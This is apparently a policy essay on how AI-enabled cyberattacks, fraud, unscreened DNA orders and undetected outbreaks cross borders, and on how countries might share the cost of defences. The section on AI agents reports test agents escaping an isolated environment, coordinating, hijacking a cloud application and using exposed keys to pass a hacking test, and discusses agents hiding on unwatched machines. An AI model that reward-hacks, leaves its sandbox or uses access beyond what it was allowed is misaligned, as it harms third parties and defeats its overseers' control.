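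In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note from June 2026, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues expect the danger to come less from new kinds of attack than from familiar ones spreading faster and further through common technology. They recommend limiting the "blast radius" of a breach, the damage an intruder can do after getting in, and say private firms have too little incentive to manage the risk well.

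In May the IMF said attackers were still held back because the most capable AI models were not widely available and because banks' specialised software was harder to attack than open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. It expected both protections to weaken quickly. The first already has, given what OpenAI's newest models did on Zero Energy, the British test network.

The IMF also thought that developing economies might be disproportionately exposed, because attackers could seek out regions with weak defences. These countries can also endanger others, mainly by leaving flaws unrepaired, though the flaws usually come from suppliers in richer countries. When a malicious program can copy itself from one machine to the next, each unrepaired machine becomes another source of infection. In 2017 WannaCry, a program of this kind that locked files for ransom, infected more than 230,000 computers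 in 150 countries. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2023) puts the losses at more than $4 billion.

Many computers in Africa remain unpatched. In 2025 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group that scans the internet for weak points, found more than 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities there, which INTERPOL describes as well documented and publicly known. About 44% were in South Africa, followed by Kenya and Nigeria. These countries have some of the most internet users on the continent, so low counts elsewhere may reflect fewer computers rather than better security.

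### Fraud from places with little policing

Fraudsters can steal from a company by deceiving its staff, without exploiting a flaw in its computers. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier and persuade a firm's finance staff to pay the wrong account. AI now helps them imitate an executive's tone and a company's jargon. INTERPOL reports that groups in South Africa mainly target companies in the United States. In Senegal, criminals tried to divert $7.9 million from a petroleum company, but the authorities froze the account in time.

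Police in many African countries lack the staff and tools to investigate cybercrime. Only 17% of the countries that answered an INTERPOL survey had a cybercrime unit of more than 100 people, and many units had fewer than ten. About 94% lacked adequate tools for examining digital evidence. Telephone companies often refuse to hand over records without a court order, which can take weeks. Laws also differ between countries, so a criminal network under pressure in one can move to another.

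AI has probably made fraud more profitable, but estimates of how much vary widely. INTERPOL (2026) put the profits of AI-enhanced fraud at 4.5 times those of traditional methods, while Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) estimated a gain of up to 50-fold for deceptive emails. Worldwide losses to fraud have reached $442 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. Weak policing abroad explains only part of these losses. When a workers' union in Massachusetts lost $6.4 million to a false payment request, investigators traced the money to seven bank accounts in the United States.

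### What the African figures measure

In a survey of police and other national agencies in Africa, which 36 of 49 countries answered, 47% of the responding countries had seen AI in cybercrime cases "occasionally" and 8% had seen it "frequently". INTERPOL (2026) added these figures together and announced in August 2026 that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes on the continent. The 55% is a share of countries and does not show what share of crimes involved AI. If all 36 countries had seen AI in one case out of 50 and ticked "occasionally", the figure would have been 100%.

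In the same survey, 72% of countries reported scam centres, which are premises where organised groups run online fraud, in some cases using captives forced to take part. That figure includes the 14% of countries that called the centres "slightly present"; without them it is 58%. Another 11% had no information. The answers are officials' impressions, and an agency that has never looked for scam centres may well believe its country has none.

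The figures for financial losses are the weakest. INTERPOL's assessment, citing a Microsoft report, says that reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025. Microsoft has called these sums the "total value of cybercrime" in Africa and attributed them to the World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025). In the *Cybercrime Atlas*, they are only the losses linked to two police operations, Serengeti in autumn 2024 and Serengeti 2.0 in summer 2025.

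Each total therefore depends on which cases the police chose to pursue. CyberScoop's *Interpol-led crackdown disrupts cybercrime networks in Africa* reported that one investment fraud in Zambia accounted for an estimated $300 million of the 2025 total. Without it, that total would be about $185 million, slightly below the 2024 total. Some of the victims may also have been outside Africa, since INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) described the losses in the first operation as worldwide.

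True losses are almost certainly higher than either total. INTERPOL also estimates at least $5 billion in direct damage in 2025, and 89% of the countries surveyed regarded under-reporting as a widespread problem. Security companies' counts do not make up for the missing reports, because each company sees mainly its own customers' machines. One firm detected about three times as much ransomware in Cabo Verde, which has roughly half a million people, as in Nigeria, which has over 200 million. Nobody can use these figures to calculate what better defences would save, but they are not evidence that cybercrime in Africa is stable or small.

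### AI agents on machines nobody watches

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, reported an intrusion into its systems that AI agents had run entirely. The agents took thousands of separate actions over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI acknowledged that they were its own.

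OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these unsolved problems got onto the internet, left messages for one another and searched other companies' systems for answers. One took control of a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and kept it as a base for later attacks. Others used Hugging Face access keys that somebody had left exposed online.

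OpenAI attributes the episode largely to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The agents were trying to pass a test, so the episode is weaker evidence that an AI system would hide abroad to escape control. Still, no human told them to attack, and they used whatever unguarded machine or key they found. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

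The two accounts describe events at well-funded technology companies, and even they struggled to monitor their systems. Agents exchanged the first unauthorised message on 12 May, and some OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity later that month, but the alert that led OpenAI to the source came only on 19 July. Hugging Face found the intruder with AI-assisted monitoring, then used AI to examine a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A ministry in a low-capacity country would probably have had neither the monitoring nor the hardware, and an agent that got into its systems could remain there for much longer.

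### Where attacks come from

The best available evidence on where offenders live suggests that attackers do not work mainly from the least protected countries. If they did, donors would have a strong selfish reason to help. Bruce and colleagues surveyed 92 investigators and intelligence specialists between March and October 2021. For each of five kinds of profit-driven cybercrime, respondents could name up to five countries as the main sources. They then rated the criminals in those countries from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill.

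A country's score for one kind of crime is its average rating, times the share of experts who named it, times ten. If half the experts named a country and gave it an average rating of 8, it would score 8 × 0.5 × 10 = 40. The overall index combines all five kinds of crime.

| Rank | Country | Overall score | Score for scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 58.4 | 21.7 |
| 2 | Ukraine | 36.4 | 11.2 |
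| 3 | China | 27.9 | 15.8 |
| 4 | United States | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| 5 | Nigeria | 21.3 | 52.2 |
| 6 | Romania | 14.8 | 13.2 |

North Korea, Britain, Brazil and India complete the top ten. Most of these are rich or large middle-income states. North Korea is the only low-income country among the first 15, and a lack of aid to its police can hardly explain its rank. Nigeria and Ghana, which score 52 and 10 for scams, better fit the idea of a fraud haven.

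Only eight of the experts surveyed for the index came from Africa and three from South America, and all had to answer in English. Participants tended to rate their own country somewhat higher, though not consistently. The survey also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the AI tools that now let less skilled people attempt more. But its ranking of the leading countries agrees with earlier case studies, and even if the ranking is wrong by a good margin, low-income countries probably don't belong at the top.

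The computers used in an attack may be in a different country from the criminals, who can rent or hijack servers abroad. Chen and colleagues mapped more than 600 million internet addresses from a public blocklist of addresses linked to attacks, spam or malicious software. The number of listed addresses rose with a region's income level. Criminals want fast connections and powerful computers, which are more common in rich places. The list is a crude measure because it consists of about 2,900 blocks, averaging some 200,000 addresses each, so it probably includes many harmless machines. It also doesn't cover the years since 2023.

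Together the two studies suggest that the poorest countries are mainly victims of cybercrime. Costa Rica's 2022 ransomware crisis mostly harmed Costa Ricans. An attack on Nigeria's customs service in August 2025 halted cargo clearance at major ports and led to about $18 million in storage fees, some of which foreign shippers may have paid. Donors that help with this kind of harm are acting chiefly out of solidarity.

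Help is also of limited use where officials lack the will to fight cybercrime. Bruce and colleagues note that officials in some of the leading countries for cybercrime may protect the criminals, and training the police there would accomplish little.

This pattern could change. If rich countries secure their own machines, attackers have more reason to use poorly defended ones elsewhere, which faster connections are making more useful. A donor might reasonably pay now to prevent this shift, though it would be relying on a forecast.

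### Which rule fits which route

Floods of traffic follow the sum rule, because each infected machine adds to the attack. The largest flood against South Africa in INTERPOL's assessment reached 312 gigabits per second. If every machine had sent 10 megabits per second, it would have taken 31,200 machines, and cleaning up 1,000 of them would have weakened the attack by about 3%. A server with a connection of 1 gigabit per second can send as much as 100 such machines. Donors should therefore fund the cheapest reductions in attack traffic, which will often be in their own countries.

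An AI agent looking for somewhere to run needs only one undefended machine, so hiding places come closest to the weakest-link rule. But a donor may slow the agent's search only slightly by securing machines in low-capacity countries. Suppose one internet address in 1,000 leads to a usable machine, and a tenth of those machines are in low-capacity countries. Securing that tenth would raise the average search from 1,000 attempts to about 1,110. The donor gains much more if machines elsewhere are already secure, or if the agent would stay hidden longer in the countries the donor helps than elsewhere.

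Payment security resembles a best-shot good because one alert bank anywhere along the chain can stop a forged order, as the Sri Lankan transfer showed. If three banks check orders independently and each misses half of all forgeries, one in eight gets through. If the bank in New York misses only one in ten, one in 40 gets through. The same improvement in Dhaka would protect Bangladesh's payments equally well, but the improvement in New York would protect every country that pays through it. However, later banks find it hard to question orders from a genuine terminal. Security therefore depends more on the weakest link than this calculation suggests, which strengthens the case for securing the sender.

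Fixing a flaw in shared software is a best-shot task, since one good fix serves everyone. Installing that fix is a weaker-link task, because every updated machine helps but those left unpatched longest let infections persist. Policing fraud is also a weaker-link task. Each competent police force leaves criminals fewer places to work undisturbed, but the most permissive countries attract the criminals whom others drive out. Aid can help only where a government wants to enforce the law but lacks the means.

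## How unscreened DNA orders and undetected outbreaks cross borders

Biological harm can cross borders when a company in one country ships made-to-order DNA to a buyer in another, or when an infected traveller carries a disease abroad before any doctor has recognised it.

### How a supplier checks an order

Biologists order DNA for research and medicine by sending a supplier the sequence of chemical letters they want, and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it. But a virus is little more than a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, so synthetic DNA could let someone make a dangerous one without a natural sample. Genetic material that cost one research team $300,000 in 2002 would cost less than $1,000 today, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay published by the American think tank IFP. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening projects.

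DNA synthesis screening happens before the supplier makes anything. The supplier checks the customer's identity, and software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Production goes ahead if nothing matches. Otherwise, staff check whether the customer belongs to the institution named on the order and has a legitimate use for the DNA, then fill or refuse the order. Under the stricter rules, they also report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compared recent international, British, American and industry standards and found that they agree on checking every customer's identity and looking more closely at anyone whose order matches the database.

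Free software can do the sequence comparison. Checking customers takes more work, because staff have to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. A new laboratory in a low-capacity country may have few publications or other records for staff to find, so a strict supplier could turn away honest researchers there. An IFP paper recommends a credential that a researcher would earn once and show to every supplier. This would probably help such laboratories most.

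### Which countries require screening

As of late 2026, no major market requires every DNA supplier to screen every order. The United States came closest on 5 November, when the White House issued a policy that binds anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who violate it can lose federal funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution. Under the 2024 framework it replaces, suppliers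 simply declared that they screened.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for checks. Other laws bar US suppliers from selling certain regulated or export-controlled sequences to unauthorised people, whoever funds the order, so every supplier has to screen at least for those (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026, *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*). Two bills in Congress would go further, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into one that covers all suppliers, including those that sell abroad. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy says that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the funds (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy).

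Elsewhere, screening of DNA orders has only been proposed or recommended, or does not exist. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reviews national policies, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) also covers regions that have no policy.

| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Compulsory for buyers with federal life sciences funding, in stages |
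| European Union | Proposed law for everyone who sells or makes synthetic DNA there |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024 |
| New Zealand | Bill for compulsory screening, stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| China and India | No national rule |
| Much of the rest of Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and parts of Latin America | No explicit rule |

The EU proposal includes fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. British ministers were considering a screening law in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

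The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary industry group whose members agree to screen orders, fills some of the gaps. Its members include the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke Biotech. But of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only 69 have screening that an outsider can identify, according to a map compiled by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss-based organisation. More suppliers probably screen without advertising it. IBBIS also interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. Some of those suppliers may well be on other continents, so the finding may reflect exporters' practices as much as Africa's.

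Zakaria and colleagues, some of whom work for IBBIS or for a maker of screening software, found that most governments without screening rules have not considered adopting them, rather than rejected them. A supplier in such a country can already install free screening software, but it may have no authority to notify if it receives a suspicious order. Aid would therefore have to pay for a competent official to handle these reports as well as for the software.

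### Machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory

These checks depend on a supplier seeing the order. A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA on the spot, so no outside company need know what its owner is making. The new US policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use, but it applies only to new ones. According to a news report summarised by 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that machines already in use remain open to abuse, and manufacturers need not buy them back.

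Few laboratories own a benchtop DNA synthesizer so far. IFP argues that building screening into the machines now is far easier than refitting thousands of them later, and says that nobody works on this full time. Built-in screening would suit low-capacity countries because the protection comes with the equipment and does not depend on a national inspectorate.

### Whether one careless supplier is enough

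DNA screening would be only as effective as its weakest link if a dangerous buyer could always find the one supplier that does not check orders. Zakaria and colleagues come close to this view, arguing that the least strict suppliers limit what everyone else's screening can achieve. They also argue that responsible companies bear costs their competitors avoid.

IFP's paper argues that this misreads how such controls work. It cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars were fitted. The paper also uses a model, developed with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande, of a buyer who may give up, get caught or try again. In the model, screening by a few suppliers brought almost no benefit, but the benefit grew rapidly once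 more than 50–60% took part. The paper sets a target of 80%.

How much partial screening helps depends on whether buyers know which suppliers screen. As a simplified example, suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders wherever a supplier uses it. Half of the buyers it catches give up or face arrest, and the others try another supplier at random. If 10% of suppliers screen, about 95% of buyers seeking dangerous DNA eventually succeed. If 50% screen, 71% succeed, and if 80% screen, 44% do. But a buyer who knows which suppliers do not screen succeeds every time unless all suppliers screen, so the weakest-link rule applies.

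The disagreement therefore depends on whether buyers can find out which suppliers screen. IFP's paper opposes public lists of those suppliers for this reason. Keeping buyers uncertain is hard, though, because laws are public, and suppliers in places without a law will stand out more as other places adopt one. Some of these suppliers screen voluntarily, which leaves buyers a little uncertain. The case for partial coverage is also weaker against an AI system that orders DNA without authorisation, since fear of arrest would not stop it. If only a tenth of the caught buyers in the example stopped trying, 80% coverage would still let about 80% of them succeed.

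Where DNA suppliers are located matters more for aid than how many countries lack screening rules. Roughly 200 companies make DNA as long as a gene, and about 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. If all three required every supplier to screen orders, about 69% of companies would be covered. Covering about 22 more companies, roughly a third of the rest, would raise that to 80%. These are shares of companies, not sales, and large companies may sell far more than small ones. Still, the largest gap in screening is in China, which can afford to close it, so diplomacy will achieve more there than aid.

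American customers can also influence foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and any supplier that wants their business would have to meet US rules. IFP reports meeting at least one German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed to qualify for US research grants. This influence is weaker under the November policy than it would be under a law covering all American buyers, and it does not reach suppliers with no American customers. Aid for suppliers in low-capacity countries would bring modest benefits today, but it would become more valuable once the big markets had closed their own gaps, because the remaining suppliers would then be the obvious choice for anyone seeking dangerous DNA.

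### Laboratories that nobody inspects

Gronvall also objects that the policy leaves open ways of making dangerous pathogens without ordering DNA. IFP considers it comparably important to secure collections of live pathogens. Many of these collections exist for good reason, since a country cannot diagnose a disease without a laboratory that handles it. Their safety depends on locks, records, trained staff, electricity and outside inspections.

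In 2023, as civil war spread in Sudan, fighters seized the National Public Health Laboratory in Khartoum, which held live samples of cholera, polio and measles. Power cuts threatened containment of the samples, according to Think Global Health, a website of the Council on Foreign Relations. No inspection scheme would have kept the fighters out, but an up-to-date inventory and a plan to move or destroy the samples might have limited the danger.

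Two kinds of scorecard compare countries. In a Joint External Evaluation, which a government requests through the World Health Organization (WHO), visiting experts score its capacities from 1 to 5, including biosafety and biosecurity. The Global Health Security Index uses published documents to score nearly every country out of 100. The average in its 2021 edition was 38.9, but that figure is now five years old and covers hospitals and disease surveillance as well as laboratory rules. Such scores are better at recording whether a law exists than whether people obey it. The index ranked the United States first in 2019, and covid-19 went on to kill over a million people there.

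A donor that started with the lowest-scoring countries could also spend its money in the wrong place. A country with weak rules but no dangerous material can do little harm by accident, while one poorly guarded freezer of such material in a middle-ranking country can lead to a great deal of harm. Among the places that hold dangerous material, overall safety depends mostly on the least secure laboratory, so a donor first needs to know where those places are.

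### How much AI helps beginners

Careless suppliers and laboratories become more dangerous if AI enables more people to use what they obtain from them. In 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest randomised trial of this effect as of mid-2026, partly funded by Sentinel Bio. It recruited 153 people without biology experience for eight weeks of laboratory work and gave a randomly chosen group access to AI models. According to IFP's essay, the models gave no substantial advantage on the complete set of tasks, but the group with AI did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks.

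If AI made no difference and each task were a separate coin toss, a score of 16 or more out of 17 would occur about once in 7,000 trials. But the same people attempted all the tasks, so a group that happened to be slightly more able would tend to lead throughout. The result therefore suggests a small, broad benefit but doesn't prove one. The wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts may have kept the benefit small. IFP's authors think this will probably be the last trial of its kind to find no substantial effect.

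Developers' own tests offer similar but less direct evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a test showing that the models do help. The trial recruited only beginners, but people with some training are probably the greater concern because they might get more out of the same advice. The IFP paper also calls for checks on contract and remotely operated laboratories, which reduce the skill customers need by performing experiments for them.

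### Finding an outbreak early

When prevention fails, much of the cost depends on how long the outbreak goes unnoticed. Suppose a disease starts with one case, the number of new cases doubles every week, and one infected person in 1,000 flies abroad while infectious. After five weeks, 63 people have caught it, and the chance that at least one has carried it abroad is about 6%. After ten weeks, the total is 2,047 and the chance is about 87%. A delay in one country can therefore force every other country the disease reaches to trace contacts, treat patients and perhaps close schools.

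The same numbers show why detection is a weaker-link good. If outbreaks are equally likely in ten countries, nine of which notice after five weeks and one after ten, the slow country accounts for about three-fifths of the outbreaks that spread abroad. Finding outbreaks a week sooner would cut the chance of spread from 87% to 64% in the slow country and from 6% to 3% in any of the others, so faster detection helps everywhere, but most where it is slowest. An attacker, however, might release a disease where surveillance is weakest, which would move detection closer to the weakest-link rule.

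Health officials usually measure how quickly a country handles an outbreak with three intervals. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days from the start of an outbreak to detect it, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven days to complete the first steps of the response. The start is the hardest date to establish, because investigators have to work backwards from known patients to the earliest one they can find. A country with few laboratories may trace only part of the chain and so record a shorter delay than the real one. It will also miss small outbreaks, which are then left out of its average. The recorded average detection time could therefore rise as surveillance improves, so a donor who uses it to judge a programme should also count how many outbreaks the country finds.

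Rich countries can spend on detection at home instead. The US president's budget request for 2026 proposed a "Biothreat Radar" to spot new pathogens within 24 hours, and $328 million to modernise disease surveillance, $30 million more than before. It would also have cut direct American spending on health abroad by 62%, according to Think Global Health. A system in the United States can detect a disease only after it arrives there, so in the example above even a perfect American detector would recover none of the ten weeks lost elsewhere.

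Detection also suits ordinary aid budgets better than most forms of hardening. The first people to fall ill live in the recipient country, so a donor can plausibly claim their welfare as its main aim and count the spending as official development assistance. Donors can also justify the expense without forecasting what AI will do. In Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, the head of Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, argues that it may not matter for public health whether a pathogen is natural or man-made. Gavi depends on donors and has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is sound because a clinic has to recognise the illness in either case. The essay also complains that donors are moving money from aid to conventional defence. The WHO was already $2.5 billion short when Think Global Health described its finances, and it had delayed surveillance work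 and cut staff.

Vaccine research is a best-shot good, meaning that its benefits depend on the most successful effort, so money for it should go to the strongest research teams, wherever they work. But weaker links can delay both the research and the delivery of vaccines. Research on a new disease can hardly begin until someone has found the disease and shared a sample or its genetic sequence. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of covid-19 vaccine. Gavi's First Response Fund aims to shorten such waits by paying for vaccines at the start of an emergency.

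### What the measures cost

Checking a customer by hand costs about $14.04, while AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 and are at least as accurate, according to a study that IFP cites. A typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70–$210, so a check by hand adds 7–20% to the price and an AI-assisted one adds about 0.6–1.7%. For a supplier with 5,000 customers in a low-capacity country, one round of checks would cost a donor about $70,000, or about $6,000 if AI did most of the work.

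Zakaria and colleagues quote a forecast of $5.95 billion for worldwide sales of DNA synthesis in 2026. If all of these sales were gene-length orders and each order needed a new check, screening every customer would cost between $33 million and $100 million a year with AI, or between $400 million and $1.2 billion by hand. The checks would probably cost less, because suppliers know their regular customers. But these estimates exclude the cost of audits, follow-up of flagged orders, and the police or health officials who would have to act on reports.

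A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, includes more of these items for one country. It estimates that compulsory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, or a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. Hovde, Weathers and Franz, who argue for a US mandate in *Competitive Compliance* (2026), expect broadly similar results there. Most of the benefit in the British estimate comes from preventing pandemics, and the risk is assumed because nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. Screening would still break even if the benefits were only 29% of what the British study assumed.

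These studies do not estimate the cost of laboratory oversight. Screening software can serve another supplier at little extra cost, but each laboratory needs its own locks, backup power, trained staff and yearly inspections. A donor that pays for a secure building and withdraws after three years may leave the recipient with higher costs than before.

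## Rules for deciding who pays and how much

Governments that agree poorer countries need stronger defences still have to divide the cost. They could charge those who benefit, those who can afford it or those who create the risk, or leave each state to pay for its own people's safety. These principles would divide the cost very differently. Suppose criminals use an AI model built in California to lock the records of a hospital in Malawi, a low-income country that builds no such models and has few users of them. Better defences would have cost $100,000.

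### Four principles and their awkward cases

If those who benefit pay, each country's bill is the total cost multiplied by its share of the total benefit. Every country then has a selfish reason to agree, as long as its bill is smaller than the protection is worth to it, and nobody has to prove who is to blame. *Making Global Benefits Pay* (Schwab, 2026), a policy brief from the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, uses this reasoning to argue that rich countries should put more money into World Bank projects that also protect them. But the principle can charge a victim for its own protection. If making a hospital safer costs $100,000, and three-quarters of the benefit goes to patients in Malawi and the rest to foreign companies whose networks connect to the hospital's, Malawi owes $75,000.

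Benefits are also hard to measure, and each country has a reason to understate its own. Schwab cites estimates that all the benefit of pandemic preparedness crosses borders if it prevents a pandemic entirely, but only 33% if it reduces infections, since foreigners then gain mainly through undisturbed trade. Outsiders would owe the whole cost of a clinic or a third of it, depending on whether it prevents a pandemic, which nobody can predict.

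Charging countries according to what they can afford avoids this problem, because statistical offices already publish national incomes. The main argument for this rule is that $1 million means far less to Germany than to Malawi, which would owe almost nothing for the hospital. The rule is harder to justify for rich states that did little to create the risk. On the UN's scale of dues, Switzerland pays nearly twice as much as the United Arab Emirates. Yet the Emirati company G42 and several American partners plan a 5-gigawatt AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

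Making those who create a risk pay for it gives them a reason to reduce it. A developer that expected to pay for break-ins might test a model for longer or repair more of the flaws it finds. Malawi would also pay nothing under this principle. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, by Bioni, Pigatto and other researchers from several think tanks and universities, proposes a milder version. It asks the G7 group of rich democracies to redress the uneven distribution of AI-related harms, mainly exclusion and discrimination, by investing in poorer countries rather than compensating them.

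Blame is often impossible to assign, however. If a French company publishes an open-weight model, a criminal in Brazil removes its safeguards and the attack on Malawi runs from a hijacked server in Romania, all of them contributed, but only the company is likely to have money that a court could reach. Costa Rica's ransomware crisis of 2022 predates ChatGPT, so if payment followed blame, AI developers would owe nothing for defences against a repeat of it. They would also owe nothing for clinics that detect natural outbreaks, even though the same clinics would detect an engineered one.

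The last option, that each state pays for its own people's safety, is what mostly happens now. Voters can punish their own government for neglecting a hospital, but not a foreign fund. The government also knows its hospitals better than a donor does, and it may put off repairs if it expects others to pay. Attacks on poor countries' networks mostly hurt people there, so much of the benefit of protection stays at home. But Malawi would have to pay the whole $100,000 for protection against a danger that came from abroad and that it had no say in. A government with so little to spend will choose much less protection than its neighbours would like.

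A broader reading of the same principle can justify aid. If a government's duty is to keep its own people safe, it should buy that safety wherever it costs least, and some of the cheapest protection for Germans may come from spending in Malawi.

### Four ways to divide $3 billion

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries better access to AI (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). A hypothetical security fund of the same size can be used to compare formulas for dividing the cost among countries. Each country would pay $30 million for every percentage point of its share.

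The UN already has a formula for dividing its regular budget among members, the scale of assessments, which the General Assembly revises every three years. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments* (2024) sets shares for 2025 to 2027 "broadly according to capacity to pay". The formula starts from national income, averaged over three and six years, and makes an allowance for debt. If a country's income per person is below the world average, the formula then discounts its national income by 80% of the percentage gap. India's income per person is roughly a fifth of the average, a gap of 80%, so the formula discounts its income by about 64%. Other members make up the difference. No country pays less than 0.001% of the budget or more than 22%, and the least developed countries, a UN category that includes Malawi, pay at most 0.01%.

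Under a plain income-share rule, each country pays in proportion to its share of world income, with no discounts or limits. Annual output, a close substitute for income, is roughly $30 trillion in the United States, $19 trillion in China, $5 trillion in Germany, $4 trillion in India and $12 billion in Malawi. *Building Financing Models to Support Global Public Goods at Scale* (2026), a policy brief from Club de Madrid, a forum of former presidents and prime ministers, puts the world total at about $114 trillion.

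A rule that charges countries by their responsibility for AI needs a way to approximate that responsibility, such as computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, from customs records and domestic production, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China. It gives no separate figures for Germany or India, but a chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the whole EU below 5% and all countries outside the EU, the United States and China at 5% combined. These are only rough upper limits for Germany and India, because the two sources' figures do not quite match.

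Contributions could also be based on developers' AI revenue. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so the two American companies earn about 91% of the combined total.

| Country | UN scale | Share of world output | Share of AI computing power | Share of the eight developers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000%: $660 million | 26.3%: $789 million | 72%: $2.16 billion | 90.9%: $2.73 billion |
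| China | 20.004%: $600 million | 16.7%: $500 million | 10%: $300 million | 9.1%: $273 million |
| Germany | 5.692%: $171 million | 4.4%: $132 million | Under 5%: under $150 million | None |
| India | 1.106%: $33 million | 3.5%: $105 million | Under 5%: under $150 million | None |
| Malawi | 0.003%: $90,000 | 0.01%: about $300,000 | Almost none | None |

The United States would pay four times as much if bills were based on revenue as it would under the UN scale, while China would pay less than half as much. The two biggest payers would therefore disagree, with the United States favouring the UN scale and China favouring revenue, and each would like the other's choice least. Germany would pay more under the UN scale than under the other formulas, partly because the scale caps the American share at 22%. For every $1 million of output, Germany would pay about $34 under the UN scale, China $32,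 the United States $22 and India $8. Under a flat rate, every country would pay $26.

Revisions to the UN scale can move large sums. China's share rose by 4.75 percentage points in the latest revision, according to The Japan Times (2024), which would add about $143 million to its bill for the $3 billion fund. China's economy has grown quickly, and its share rises to reflect that growth within a few years, while the American share has stayed at its limit.

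Computing power is a poor measure of danger. A chip that picks advertisements counts as much as one that trains a model to find software flaws, and a developer with few chips can still publish a model that criminals misuse. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it, because companies rent computing power across borders. Smuggling also distorts the figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025. If Epoch AI's customs data, which put China's share at 10%, credited all of those chips to other countries, China's real share would be 15% and its bill $450 million.

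Charging by revenue has the opposite fault, because a company that gives its model away earns little from it and would pay little, even though it cannot cut off criminals who have downloaded it. Epoch AI's comparison of eight companies also leaves out Google, and including it would raise the American share further.

The UN bases peacekeeping payments on both wealth and responsibility. The five permanent members of the Security Council, which have a special responsibility for peace, pay about 19% more than their regular share, and the extra money covers discounts for poorer members. According to UN figures, the 2025 rates were 26.16% for the United States and 23.79% for China. At those rates, they would pay $785 million and $714 million toward a $3 billion fund. States that host leading AI developers could pay a similar surcharge. Governments would negotiate its size without having to prove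 how much harm each developer had caused.

### Common duties and unequal shares

Climate negotiators have argued about how to combine responsibility with ability to pay since 1992, when the UN climate convention adopted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Under this principle, all states share a duty to protect the climate, but those that have emitted more and can afford more should do more. The convention listed the rich states that had to act first, which did not include China or India. Developing countries have defended this division ever since. The United States has long objected to it, more strongly as China became the largest emitter. The Paris Agreement of 2015 asks every country to choose its own pledge but still requires developed countries to provide finance.

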